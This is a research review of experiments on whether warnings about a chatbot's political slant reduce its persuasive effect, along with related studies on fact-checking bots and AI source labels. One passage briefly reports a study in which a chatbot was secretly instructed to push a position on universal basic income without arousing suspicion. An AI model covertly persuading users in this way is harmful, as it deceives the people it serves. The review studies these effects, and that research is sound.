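The other two groups read that ChatGPT was biased towards their out-party, the party they oppose. In the light version, Republicans read that its training data included a lot of left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, so its answers might favour progressive views. Democrats read that the data included a lot of right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites, so its answers might favour conservative views. Independents had to say which party they felt closer to, and got the warning given to that party's supporters.

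The heavy version changed the light version's claim that the skew "may cause" slanted answers to a claim that it "causes" them. It also added facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler, had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had donated to many other Democrats. They also saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, at a 2017 awards ceremony. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party over economic innovation and the redistribution of wealth. They saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House in 2025.

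The researchers could link Altman to either party using only accurate facts and authentic pictures. A rival company, a campaign or an opponent in an AI debate could do the same. The researchers' claims about training data were less well supported. After the survey, they told participants that research on the nature and direction of chatbots' biases was still inconclusive.

### How much belief change the warnings removed

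After the conversation, everyone answered the original question again. The researchers scored agreement with the misconception from 0 to 4, giving 0 to anyone who had switched to the economists' statement. A negative change in this score means ChatGPT persuaded people.

| Message before the conversation | Average change in agreement | Belief change lost, in points (95% interval) | Share of belief change lost (95% interval) |
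|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | – | – |
| Undirected warning | about −1.17 | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) | about 2% |
| Light out-party warning | −0.93 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | 23% (9 to 35%) |
| Heavy out-party warning | −0.86 | 0.34 (0.17 to 0.51) | 28% (16 to 40%) |

The last figure comes from comparing the heavy group with the group that saw no message:

(1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 0.34 / 1.20 ≈ 0.28.

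The heavy warning removed 28% of the belief change that ChatGPT would otherwise have produced. About 72% remained, with a plausible range of 60% to 84%.

The warnings also kept some people from changing their minds completely. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no message ended up not agreeing with it at all or choosing the economists' statement, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning.

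The heavy warning reduced belief change by only 0.07 points more than the light one, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the donations and the photograph reduced persuasion beyond the effect of the claim about training data. DiGiuseppe and Robison had predicted only that the heavy warning would reduce persuasion.

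The same pattern appeared on four of the six topics, but the researchers caution against interpreting the differences between topics. Each group was small, and someone who believes in rent control probably differs in other ways from someone who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves.

### Arguing back or switching off

DiGiuseppe and Robison considered three ways a warning could make a conversation less persuasive. People might decide from the warning alone that a biased source is not worth the effort, and pay little attention to its arguments. They might stay engaged but dismiss the evidence. Or they might look harder for counterarguments to defend a belief that the other side seemed to be attacking. People who disengage should write little, while those defending a belief should write more and raise more objections.

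Counting words was easy, but measuring how much people argued took more work. The researchers had 2,010 usable transcripts and asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, to read them two at a time and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative. They paired each transcript at random with 30 others, which came to about 60,000 comparisons, and then did the same for dismissiveness. To turn the comparisons into scores they used a Bradley–Terry model, a method that also underlies rankings of chess players. If two people have scores a and b, and we leave ties aside, the probability that the grader picks the first as more argumentative is

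eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the gap between two scores shows how reliably the grader prefers one transcript.

People who read the heavy warning wrote more, and more argumentatively, than the control group. They showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive, though dismissiveness was rare in every group and therefore harder to measure reliably.

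DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that the warning set off motivated reasoning, in which people put effort into defending a conclusion they want to keep. The warned group was less persuaded even though it took a more active part in the conversation, whereas Chaiken's work would lead us to expect the largest effect on people who skim. If DiGiuseppe and Robison are right, asking people to pay closer attention would not necessarily stop them from discounting a model they see as slanted.

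The transcripts do not settle the matter, because arguing could be either a cause or a result of staying unconvinced. A person who takes the shortcut and decides in the first few seconds not to believe ChatGPT still has two more messages to write, and may fill them with objections. If people were mainly defending their party, we might also expect the warnings to work best on the strongest partisans, but the researchers found no significant sign of that.

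Arguing back also changed what people read. GPT-4.1's instructions stayed the same, but it responded to each objection, so warned and unwarned participants did not see identical text. An objection might have drawn out a better rebuttal, which would have hidden some of the discounting, or led the model away from its strongest point, which would have exaggerated it. Hovland and Weiss's experiment controlled the text more strictly, since their students read the same article under different names. The judges in the immigration debate would resemble the Yale students more than DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants, because they only read a transcript and the debaters could not respond to their objections.

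### Who responded, and what happened to trust

Right-wing media had paid considerable attention to "woke AI" before the experiment, so Republicans might already have been discounting ChatGPT, and a warning would then have had less effect on them. After the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison asked everyone whether they thought ChatGPT leaned left, leaned right or was roughly neutral. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe that it was biased against their party. The out-party warnings made this belief more common in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The −1.20 in the control group therefore includes any effect of ChatGPT's existing reputation, which was poor among some Republicans.

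Both parties were less persuaded after a warning. The reduction was larger among Democrats, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The wording also differed slightly between the parties. The light warning for Republicans included the statement that AI systems "are designed to be neutral", but the version for Democrats did not, so the Democrats' warning may have been somewhat stronger.

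The warning's effect did not differ significantly with strength of partisanship, dislike of the other party, or self-reported knowledge of the topic. Prior trust in AI made no clear difference either. It also did not matter whether the person's own party tends to favour the misconception. For example, a Republican who supports rent control would read that ChatGPT leans left and then hear it argue against rent control, a position many conservatives would welcome. The warning still appeared to make people in that situation discount the argument.

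These null results are weaker evidence than the main finding. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited enough people to detect a 25% fall in persuasion across a whole group, but each subgroup test relies on fewer people. The warnings could therefore affect strong partisans noticeably more than weak ones even though the experiment didn't detect a difference.

The heavy warning lowered general trust in chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. It had a larger effect on judgments about the particular conversation, lowering ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations. It also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their own opinions again (by 0.20) and less keen on politicians using it to learn about policy (by 0.24). A company that monitored only its customers' overall trust could miss most of the warning's effect.

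Other researchers have also found that trust can fall without a matching change in beliefs. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), some participants read an explanation of why AI-generated content can mislead before they read a misleading AI-generated article. Their general trust in AI fell, but they did not rely significantly less on the article.

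### Whether the party matters, or any warning would do

The undirected warning had almost no effect, and both out-party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than it did. This suggests that merely mentioning bias is not enough to reduce persuasion. But the undirected warning was also gentler in tone than the partisan ones, since it reassured people that the data were diverse and that companies were dealing with the problem.

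A blunter warning can reduce persuasion without mentioning a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 other political topics with Grok 4.5, and the model argued against their initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced belief change by 48% (95% interval 37 to 60%) and did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which answer the model would argue for made no significant difference.

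DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy partisan warning reduced persuasion by a smaller percentage than Orchinik and Rand's warnings (28% against 48%), but by about four times as many points, because there was much more persuasion to reduce. Without a warning, Orchinik and Rand's participants moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warnings reduced this by about 2. DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group moved 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, equivalent to 30 points out of 100, and the heavy warning reduced this by 8.5. The topics, models and questions all differed, so neither comparison shows which kind of warning is stronger.

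Orchinik and Rand's result makes the partisan explanation less certain. Participants who read that ChatGPT favoured the other party learned both that it was not neutral and that it was against their side. DiGiuseppe and Robison could have separated the effects of these by telling another group that ChatGPT was biased in favour of their own party. If that message had reduced persuasion just as much, people would be discounting bias of any kind. If it had left persuasion unchanged or increased it, the original message's effect would depend on which party ChatGPT was said to favour. Without such a group, the experiment shows that an alleged bias towards the other party reduces persuasion, but not how much of the reduction is due to the party.

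Some warnings fail altogether. The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (2026) describes research from Cornell University in which bots leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants' views moved toward the bots' bias. Mor Naaman of Cornell says that his team warned people before and after the exchange and that "nothing helped". Like the result for the undirected warning, this counts against the idea that any mention of bias will make people wary. The successful warnings all gave people a reason to think that the model was taking a side, either by attributing a partisan leaning to it or by saying that someone might have prompted it to persuade.

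### When researchers measure beliefs about neutrality

Researchers can also ask people how objective they think AI is, rather than telling them that a model is biased, and see whether the sceptics are harder to persuade. Goel, Bergeron and colleagues (2025) did this in *Artificial Influence?*, and their results look less favourable to this view. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. All participants who had a conversation talked to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds, but the researchers told some that their partner was ChatGPT, some that it was a human expert and some that it was a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

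The conversations made people less certain of their beliefs under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The label "expert" was significantly more effective than "fellow respondent", but "ChatGPT" was not. People who saw AI as objective or knowledgeable were not significantly more persuaded by ChatGPT than people who did not. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) discusses the study and concludes that there was little evidence that ChatGPT persuaded people because of its identity, and that the strength of the content may matter more.

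DiGiuseppe and Robison object that this study measured beliefs about AI's neutrality without changing them. People who think AI is objective may differ from sceptics in many other ways, some of which could hide a real effect. For example, they may have used AI more often and be less impressed by a fluent answer, which would make them harder to persuade and could cancel out the persuasive effect of believing that AI is neutral. Random assignment avoids this problem because the warned and unwarned groups start out alike on average.

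The two findings are also compatible. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the warning had an effect, but that prior trust in AI did not predict how strongly people reacted to it. Few people held firm opinions about ChatGPT's politics at the time, so a survey would have found few people convinced it was partisan to compare with everyone else, whereas the warnings convinced some. Goel expects AI's messages to lose influence if public trust in AI declines, either generally or within particular groups, as has happened to human experts in polarised settings.

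In contrast, Orchinik and Rand cite two other studies of measured beliefs in which people who distrusted AI were less persuaded by talking to it. The same caution applies to these studies, since people who distrust AI may be harder to persuade in general.

### From an asserted slant to a perceived one

DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was slanted, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers noticed a slant in the answers themselves. The warning was a good way to isolate the effect of a belief about the speaker, but it may exaggerate the effect of slant that people notice on their own. Participants received it immediately before the conversation, from researchers they had little reason to doubt, who told them what to look out for. A reader who merely senses a liberal tone may never explicitly think that the model is against her. On the other hand, a person who has spent months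 hearing politicians and friends call a chatbot biased may believe it more firmly than someone who has read a paragraph about it. Between 76% and 80% of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants could correctly say afterwards whether they had read about a bias and which one it was, so about a fifth had missed or forgotten what they were told.

A party label alone may not be enough to make people resist an argument. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025) found no significant difference in how open people were to other views when a counterargument came from a supporter of their own party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's party and its stance. This changed how warmly people felt towards the two parties, but had no clear effect on people's own positions. DiGiuseppe and Robison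 acknowledge similar results for policy information that conflicts with party cues, and suggest that open political conflict is a bigger obstacle. They cite an experiment by Jin Woo Kim in which information about the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, shifted opinion by 6 percentage points in a calm setting, but by only 3 points when Kim first reinforced people's party identities and then delivered the information rudely. An accusation of bias may fall between a bare label and that kind of hostility.

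The six topics were also unusually favourable to ChatGPT, since it could appeal to a consensus among economists on each of them. Goel thinks it may be much harder to change the opinion that there is too much immigration than to correct the claim that immigrants commit more crimes than citizens. On a question of opinion, a model has no consensus to appeal to, and its perceived politics might have more effect on whether it persuades people. It might also persuade so few people that a warning could barely reduce its effect.

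GPT-4.1 was an older model that did not reason at length before answering, and each person talked to it once. A newer model might persuade more people despite a warning, or might handle their objections better. The effect of repeated use is harder to predict. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people a chatbot for everyday use and secretly instructed it to promote a position on universal basic income when it could do so without arousing suspicion. This had a small but statistically significant effect. The researchers recommend measuring how often people encounter persuasive content in ordinary use, as well as how well it works. Studies of a reputation for bias should measure both too, because people in a survey have to talk to ChatGPT, but in ordinary life someone who thinks it favours the other party can open a different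 chatbot and never hear its arguments.

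## The view that people weigh the answer more than the model's politics

DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced ChatGPT's effect on people's beliefs by only 28%. In several other experiments, a chatbot's politics made even less difference. Their results support the view that people assume by default that a machine is informed and impartial, and that a specific answer with evidence influences them even when they see a slant in it.

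Psychologists call this default the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume a machine's output is objective and accurate because a machine produced it. DiGiuseppe and Robison argue that a chatbot that comes to seem partisan could lose the benefit of this assumption, so the heuristic alone does not imply that perceived slant is harmless. Perceived slant would matter little only if people responded mainly to what the answer contains.

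Some independent evidence suggests that people respond mainly to content. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises a large experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which prompting models to give dense information increased persuasion most. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* found that counterarguments based on evidence made people more open to other views than emotional ones did, and that the speaker's party had no significant effect on this openness. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that more persuasive replies could be less accurate, so people may be responding to the amount of apparent evidence without judging how good it is.

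### Fact-checks from a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the most direct test. It describes two studies, with 705 Americans in total, that used a pair of fact-checking chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The left bot could search only news outlets that the AllSides media bias chart places on the left, and it was instructed to convey left-leaning principles. The right bot had the equivalent right-leaning outlets and instructions. Both bots opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, kept their answers under 300 words, and cited at least three articles from their permitted outlets and, where possible, a fact-checker such as Snopes.

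The researchers never stated either bot's politics. Participants could infer them from a list of example outlets, which included the Guardian and Mother Jones for the left bot and Breitbart and Newsmax for the right one. Each citation also carried a coloured badge, blue for left-leaning sources and red for right-leaning ones. Most participants read these signals correctly.

In study 1, 412 people rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". The headlines were balanced between true and false, and between those that would help Democrats and those that would help Republicans, according to an earlier group of 356 raters. Participants then questioned one bot about four headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, in random order, and rated each headline again. In study 2, another 293 people chose one of the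 bots and used it for all eight headlines.

| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Average change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
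| False headline, bot said unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A correct verdict typically moved trust by nearly a point, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Some of the change could come from rating the headlines twice, since nobody did so without using a bot, but repetition alone would not make trust rise after one verdict and fall after another.

The bot's politics made much less difference than its verdict. In study 1, trust in true headlines rose significantly more when the bot shared the participant's politics, but the researchers called the difference negligible. For false headlines, how close people thought the bot's politics were to their own made no significant difference in either study.

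The bots' wrong verdicts give some reason to doubt that evidence persuades people. When a bot called a true headline false, trust fell by about as much as it rose when the bot called a true headline true. People who were weighing the evidence should have resisted the mistakes more. Participants did resist somewhat when a bot called a false headline true, but they may have found those headlines harder to believe in the first place. The mistakes were also fairly rare and probably involved headlines that were hard to check. Still, the results are about as consistent with readers accepting the verdict at the top of the answer as with readers studying the sources below it. He and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations by showing some participants a verdict without evidence.

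An earlier experiment found less benefit from a chatbot's fact-checks. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's checks could lower belief in true news that it wrongly called false, and raise belief in dubious headlines when it was unsure. He and colleagues report that ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines in that experiment as true, while their own bots got 80% to 91% of true headlines right. They suspect that their result was also better because they used live web search, more recent headlines and real conversations instead of screenshots. People followed wrong answers in both experiments, so the benefit of a fact-checker depends heavily on its accuracy.

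Politics had a much larger effect on which bot people wanted to use. In study 2, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left bot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right one. Republicans on X likewise tend to ask Grok rather than Perplexity for fact-checks.

### When distance from the bot mattered

The exception concerned true headlines that were politically distant from the reader, such as good news for Democrats read by a strong conservative. He and colleagues placed participants, bots and headlines on seven-point political scales. Let B be the distance between a participant and the bot as she perceived it, and H the distance between her and the headline. For true headlines in study 1, the part of their regression that involves the bot's politics is

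0.099 × B − 0.051 × B × H.

One more point of distance from the bot therefore changes the predicted gain in trust by

0.099 − 0.051 × H.

The effect of 0.099 applies only when H is zero, meaning that the headline matches the reader's politics exactly. In that case, people seem to trust the headline more after a politically distant bot has checked it. The effect shrinks as the headline gets further from the reader's politics and turns negative at H = 0.099 / 0.051, or about 1.9.

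For a fairly close headline (H = 1), an extra point of distance from the bot adds 0.099 − 0.051 = 0.048 to the change in trust. For a distant one (H = 4), it subtracts 0.204 − 0.099 = 0.105. Suppose a very conservative participant (1 on the scale) reads a true headline that is moderately good for Democrats (5). If she moves from a bot she sees as moderate (4) to one she sees as very liberal (7), her distance from the bot grows by three points. The model predicts that her trust will rise by about 0.32 less, which is about a third of the average gain of 0.93 from a correct verdict.

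That is a large discount, but it applies to an extreme combination of reader, bot and headline. In direct comparisons between groups, bots that people saw as distant did significantly worse on distant headlines than bots at a middling distance. There were no significant differences for close headlines, so the small positive effect at H = 1 may not be real. The interaction did not appear for false headlines. It did not appear in study 2 either, probably because most people there had picked a bot that shared their politics.

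Readers may consider whether the bot had a motive for its verdict. A conservative might expect a liberal bot to confirm good news for Democrats, and so learn little when it does. If the same bot confirms good news for Republicans, it goes against its apparent side, which could make the verdict more convincing. This would explain why the effect of distance changes sign, but He and colleagues did not test it. If this is right, people do take a model's politics into account, but they consider whether the particular answer favors the model's side rather than discounting every answer from a model on the opposing side.

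### Chatbots that pushed a political position

A reliable report can settle whether many headlines are true, but not how much a city should spend on welfare. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) studied judgments like this spending decision with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Each participant talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model that is now very old. No participant knew beforehand that the chatbot might be biased.

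In one task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900, or covenant marriages, which are harder to end than ordinary ones. They then asked the chatbot about each topic and gave their opinions again. In the other task, they acted as a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and submitted a final version.

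People moved towards the chatbot's position even when it opposed their party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The biased versions used similar persuasive techniques to the neutral one but stressed different considerations, such as fairness for the liberal version and security for the conservative one.

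The experiment is also a rough test of whether people discounted a chatbot whose politics opposed their own. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version multiplied the odds of a more conservative shift by about 4.2 among Democrats and 4.1 among Republicans, compared with the neutral version. If Democrats had discounted it heavily, their figure should have been much lower. But each condition had only about 50 people from each party, so the true figure for one party could be more than twice the other's. The test is also limited because few participants can have had firm views on the Lacey Act.

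After both tasks, the researchers asked whether the chatbots had seemed biased in any way. In the biased conditions, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said yes. Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of noticing the bias, and conclude that people who recognised it were influenced about as much as those who did not. This is the result that most directly supports the view that noticing a lean does not protect people from it, but their statistical test could easily have missed a protective effect. They used a model of the form

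change in opinion = a + b × L + c × C + d × D,

where L and C are 1 for people who talked to the liberal or conservative chatbot, D is 1 for people who correctly judged whether it was biased, and positive changes are conservative. The coefficient d measures whether noticing bias moves everyone in the same political direction. It does not measure whether noticing makes a chatbot less influential.

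Suppose the liberal chatbot moves people who don't notice its bias by −2, the conservative one moves them by +2, and noticing the bias halves both effects. People who notice then end up one point further right than those who don't if they talked to the liberal chatbot, and one point further left if they talked to the conservative one. In groups of equal size these differences cancel, so d is zero even though noticing halved the chatbots' influence. Testing whether noticing protects people would require separate terms for noticing each chatbot's bias (L × D and C × D).

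Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to find an effect, and that they measured whether participants recognised the slant only after the conversations. Being won over by the chatbot might have led some participants to judge it fair. The experiment is good evidence that slanted answers can move people across party lines, but it only weakly supports the claim that recognising the slant makes no difference.

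Subtler slants can also influence readers who do not share them. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, another old model. Compared with Wikipedia, summaries with a liberal framing moved opinions on related issues 0.21 points to the left on a five-point scale, with nearly the same shift among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Summaries with a conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have written less convincingly when instructed to write against its own liberal tendency. Liberal readers may also have been quicker to reject the other side's framing,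 and the results are consistent with either explanation.

### Whether people take AI to be impartial

People could follow a chatbot's answers without thinking it impartial, so the machine heuristic needs separate evidence. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) compared AI with several kinds of human source in their experiments on openness to opposing views, which they describe in an earlier conference paper, *Receptive to AI*. Everyone in an experiment read the same message opposing their own position, and only the named source varied.

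For a message about universal healthcare, participants rated ChatGPT as less biased than another participant (4.14 against 4.64) and more informative (6.16 against 5.30). They also thought it was less biased than a human expert (4.21 against 5.06) and less intent on persuading them. People were more receptive to a message about vaccination if they thought it came from Google's Bard rather than a social media influencer. On gun control, they were more receptive to PaLM 2, another Google model, than to an advocacy group, and they also felt about 4.5 points warmer on a feeling thermometer towards people on the other side of the issue.

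It is easy to seem more impartial than an influencer or an advocacy group. The comparison with an expert is more impressive, but all three show only that people saw ChatGPT as less biased than a human source arguing the same case, not that they saw it as neutral. Openness also doesn't guarantee better beliefs. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, quotes Tormala's caution that the research is "agnostic to whether or not the information is accurate", so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

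In *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, Moon and Kahlor (2025) asked whether an AI label could reduce partisan reactions to corrections. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or COVID-19 that blamed one of the parties, for example for sending COVID funds to its own side. They then read a correction that cited either human scientists or AI. People found a false post more credible when it attacked the other party, but partisanship affected their judgments of the correction less when it came from AI. They also had less trust in a story that favoured their own party after an AI fact-check refuted it.

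Moon and Kahlor attribute this to AI's perceived impartiality. But scientists are a politically divisive source on climate change and COVID-19, so replacing them with any less familiar source might have helped. An experiment, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024), found that fact-checks still helped people tell true from false when they knew AI had been involved. This held even for people without a favourable attitude to AI. In some cases, knowing about the AI also led Republicans to see less political bias in the fact-checks.

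Some people prefer AI even to sources from their own party. In *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, 284 people doing a political fact-checking task preferred AI to sources from the other party by 0.47 standard deviations and to sources from their own party by 0.23. They recognised that all the sources were equally competent. When the task was to sort shapes, they still preferred AI to the other party's supporters but not to their own party's. One would expect this difference if people chose AI for its neutrality on political questions.

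The results are different when AI writes the news. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans pairs of headlines styled as social media posts and varied the outlet and the author. People trusted news from a fictitious "AI News" as little as news from the opposing side's outlet and were no more willing to read it, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the AI. This held for both divisive and uncontroversial topics, regardless of people's general views of AI.

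People may want AI to check claims for them but not to replace journalists. That would reconcile these findings, but no one has tested it directly. The health experiment in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* is harder to explain this way, because the AI was answering people's own arguments. Participants rated a chatbot as less neutral when they knew it was AI than when they thought it was human, by about half a standard deviation. Those who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic changed their minds more, but the researchers measured that belief after the conversation, so a persuasive conversation might have improved people's opinion of machines. The researchers also suggest that bad experiences and news coverage of manipulative chatbots may have made people more wary since the earlier experiments. If so, AI could lose its earlier reputation for impartiality.

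### Labels that reveal an AI author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that telling people an AI wrote a message neither increased nor reduced its effect. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were not told who wrote it. The AI label should have increased the argument's effect if an assumption of impartiality made AI much more persuasive, and reduced it if people distrusted AI.

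The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). A 28% loss, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, would have reduced the effect by about 2.7 points, which is outside that interval. Messages with the human label raised support by 1.04 points more than those with the AI label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

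Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and deliberately chose policies that do not divide the parties. The word "expert" in the label may also have offset some distrust of AI. They note that people may react differently to a named model if it comes to have partisan content or partisan users. Their result shows that knowing a machine wrote an argument need not make it less persuasive, but not how people respond when they think the model is partisan.

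Labels more often affect what people say about a message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. In another, people considered an adviser less competent once they knew it was AI but were just as willing to use its advice.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026), however, reports that source labels affected how 505 people judged fallacies in arguments, and that language models doing the same task were less affected. The effect on people appeared across the political spectrum, even though the researchers had tried to keep the arguments politically neutral. Judging a debate is more like spotting a fallacy than giving an opinion on a policy, so labels may affect debate verdicts even though they did not affect opinions.

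In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view than people who thought it was human. The estimate is very uncertain (3% to 83%), and the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random. People may be more easily persuaded by an opponent they think is an AI, or they may be more likely to think an opponent is an AI after it has changed their minds.

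### Why the warning experiment came out differently

He and colleagues call the effect of the bot's politics negligible, and DiGiuseppe and Robison call the effect of their warning meaningful. For true headlines, the two effects are closer in size than these words suggest. He and colleagues express theirs as a Cliff's delta of 0.11. Pick one change in trust at random from people using a bot that shares their politics and one from people using a bot that opposes them. Delta is the probability that the first is larger minus the probability that it is smaller. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning had an effect of 0.223 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a gap of s standard deviations corresponds to

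delta = 2Φ(s/√2) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For s = 0.223, delta is about 0.13. Real answers on short rating scales do not follow a bell curve, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a mismatch with the bot's politics and a warning about ChatGPT's politics seem to have had similar effects relative to the ordinary variation between people. The experiments disagree more clearly about false headlines, where He and colleagues found no effect of perceived congruence.

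How people learned of the slant may explain some of this. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had to infer it from outlets and badges, and someone who sees a red badge may conclude only that the bot reads conservative news. Fisher and colleagues gave participants no hint. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned theirs explicitly, which left less to interpretation.

The tasks also differed. Most people have little at stake in a headline they have just seen, and they can often find out whether it is true with a search. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants had an existing belief to defend, which gave them more reason to look for a flaw in the speaker. The bots in He and colleagues' study could also cite Snopes or Reuters, so a reader who distrusted Breitbart had another source to rely on. Yet Fisher and colleagues' participants were making value judgments and still followed chatbots from the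 other political side, so the type of question cannot fully explain the different results. Those participants may have had no settled opinion to defend, or may have followed the chatbots because nobody had warned them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's comparison used random assignment, but He and colleagues' main analysis relied on participants' perceptions of each bot's politics, reported after the fact-checks. People who found a bot's answers convincing may have then judged it closer to their own politics, which would make political distance look more harmful than it was. Comparing the bots by their actual slants avoids this problem in study 1, because everyone used both bots in random order. But the bots also wrote different answers and cited different articles, so a difference in results could come from the text as well as from its perceived politics.

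The experiments also used different baselines. DiGiuseppe and Robison had an unwarned control group, whereas He and colleagues compared a left-leaning bot with a right-leaning one and had no neutral bot. If people discount any openly partisan source, even one on their own side, both bots would lose influence and comparing them would not reveal the loss. Bots at a moderate distance did better when they checked distant headlines, which hints that neutral bots may have an advantage.

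No study has directly tested any of these explanations. He and colleagues suggest that the machine heuristic explains their results, but they could not test this because they had no human fact-checker giving the same answers. An experiment could show everyone identical fact-checks, attribute them to a person or an AI, and vary whether participants learn of a left-wing, right-wing or neutral leaning from an explicit warning or only from the outlets. If it used both new headlines and beliefs that participants already held, it could show whether the warning, the task or the assumption that machines are impartial accounts for the difference.

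## Whether the name of the model or developer matters apart from the text

The simplest way to learn whether a model's name affects readers is to show everyone the same answer and reveal the name to only some of them. If readers reacted only to the text, both groups would respond alike. A study by He and colleagues found that most people chose the fact-checking bot nearer their own politics, but no participant saw the same answer under two names. Another study tested the real names of the two chatbots that people on X, Elon Musk's social network, ask to check posts.

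### Who asks which chatbot

An X user can reply "@grok is this true?" to a post and get a public answer, usually within about a minute. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar bot there. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users sent to the two bots between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. The total has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator reported an early estimate of almost 1.4 million, and Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite 1,555,275 from a September 2026 revision.

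People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and people who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Both bots operate on X, so the overall politics of X's users cannot explain this difference. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans, so the parties did not differ in whose posts they doubted more.

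Accuracy does not explain the preference well either, since the two bots agreed with human fact-checkers at similar rates. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. But when both bots rated the same post, they agreed with each other in only 52.6% of cases. In 13.6%, one called the claim true and the other called it false, so a Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity would get opposite verdicts.

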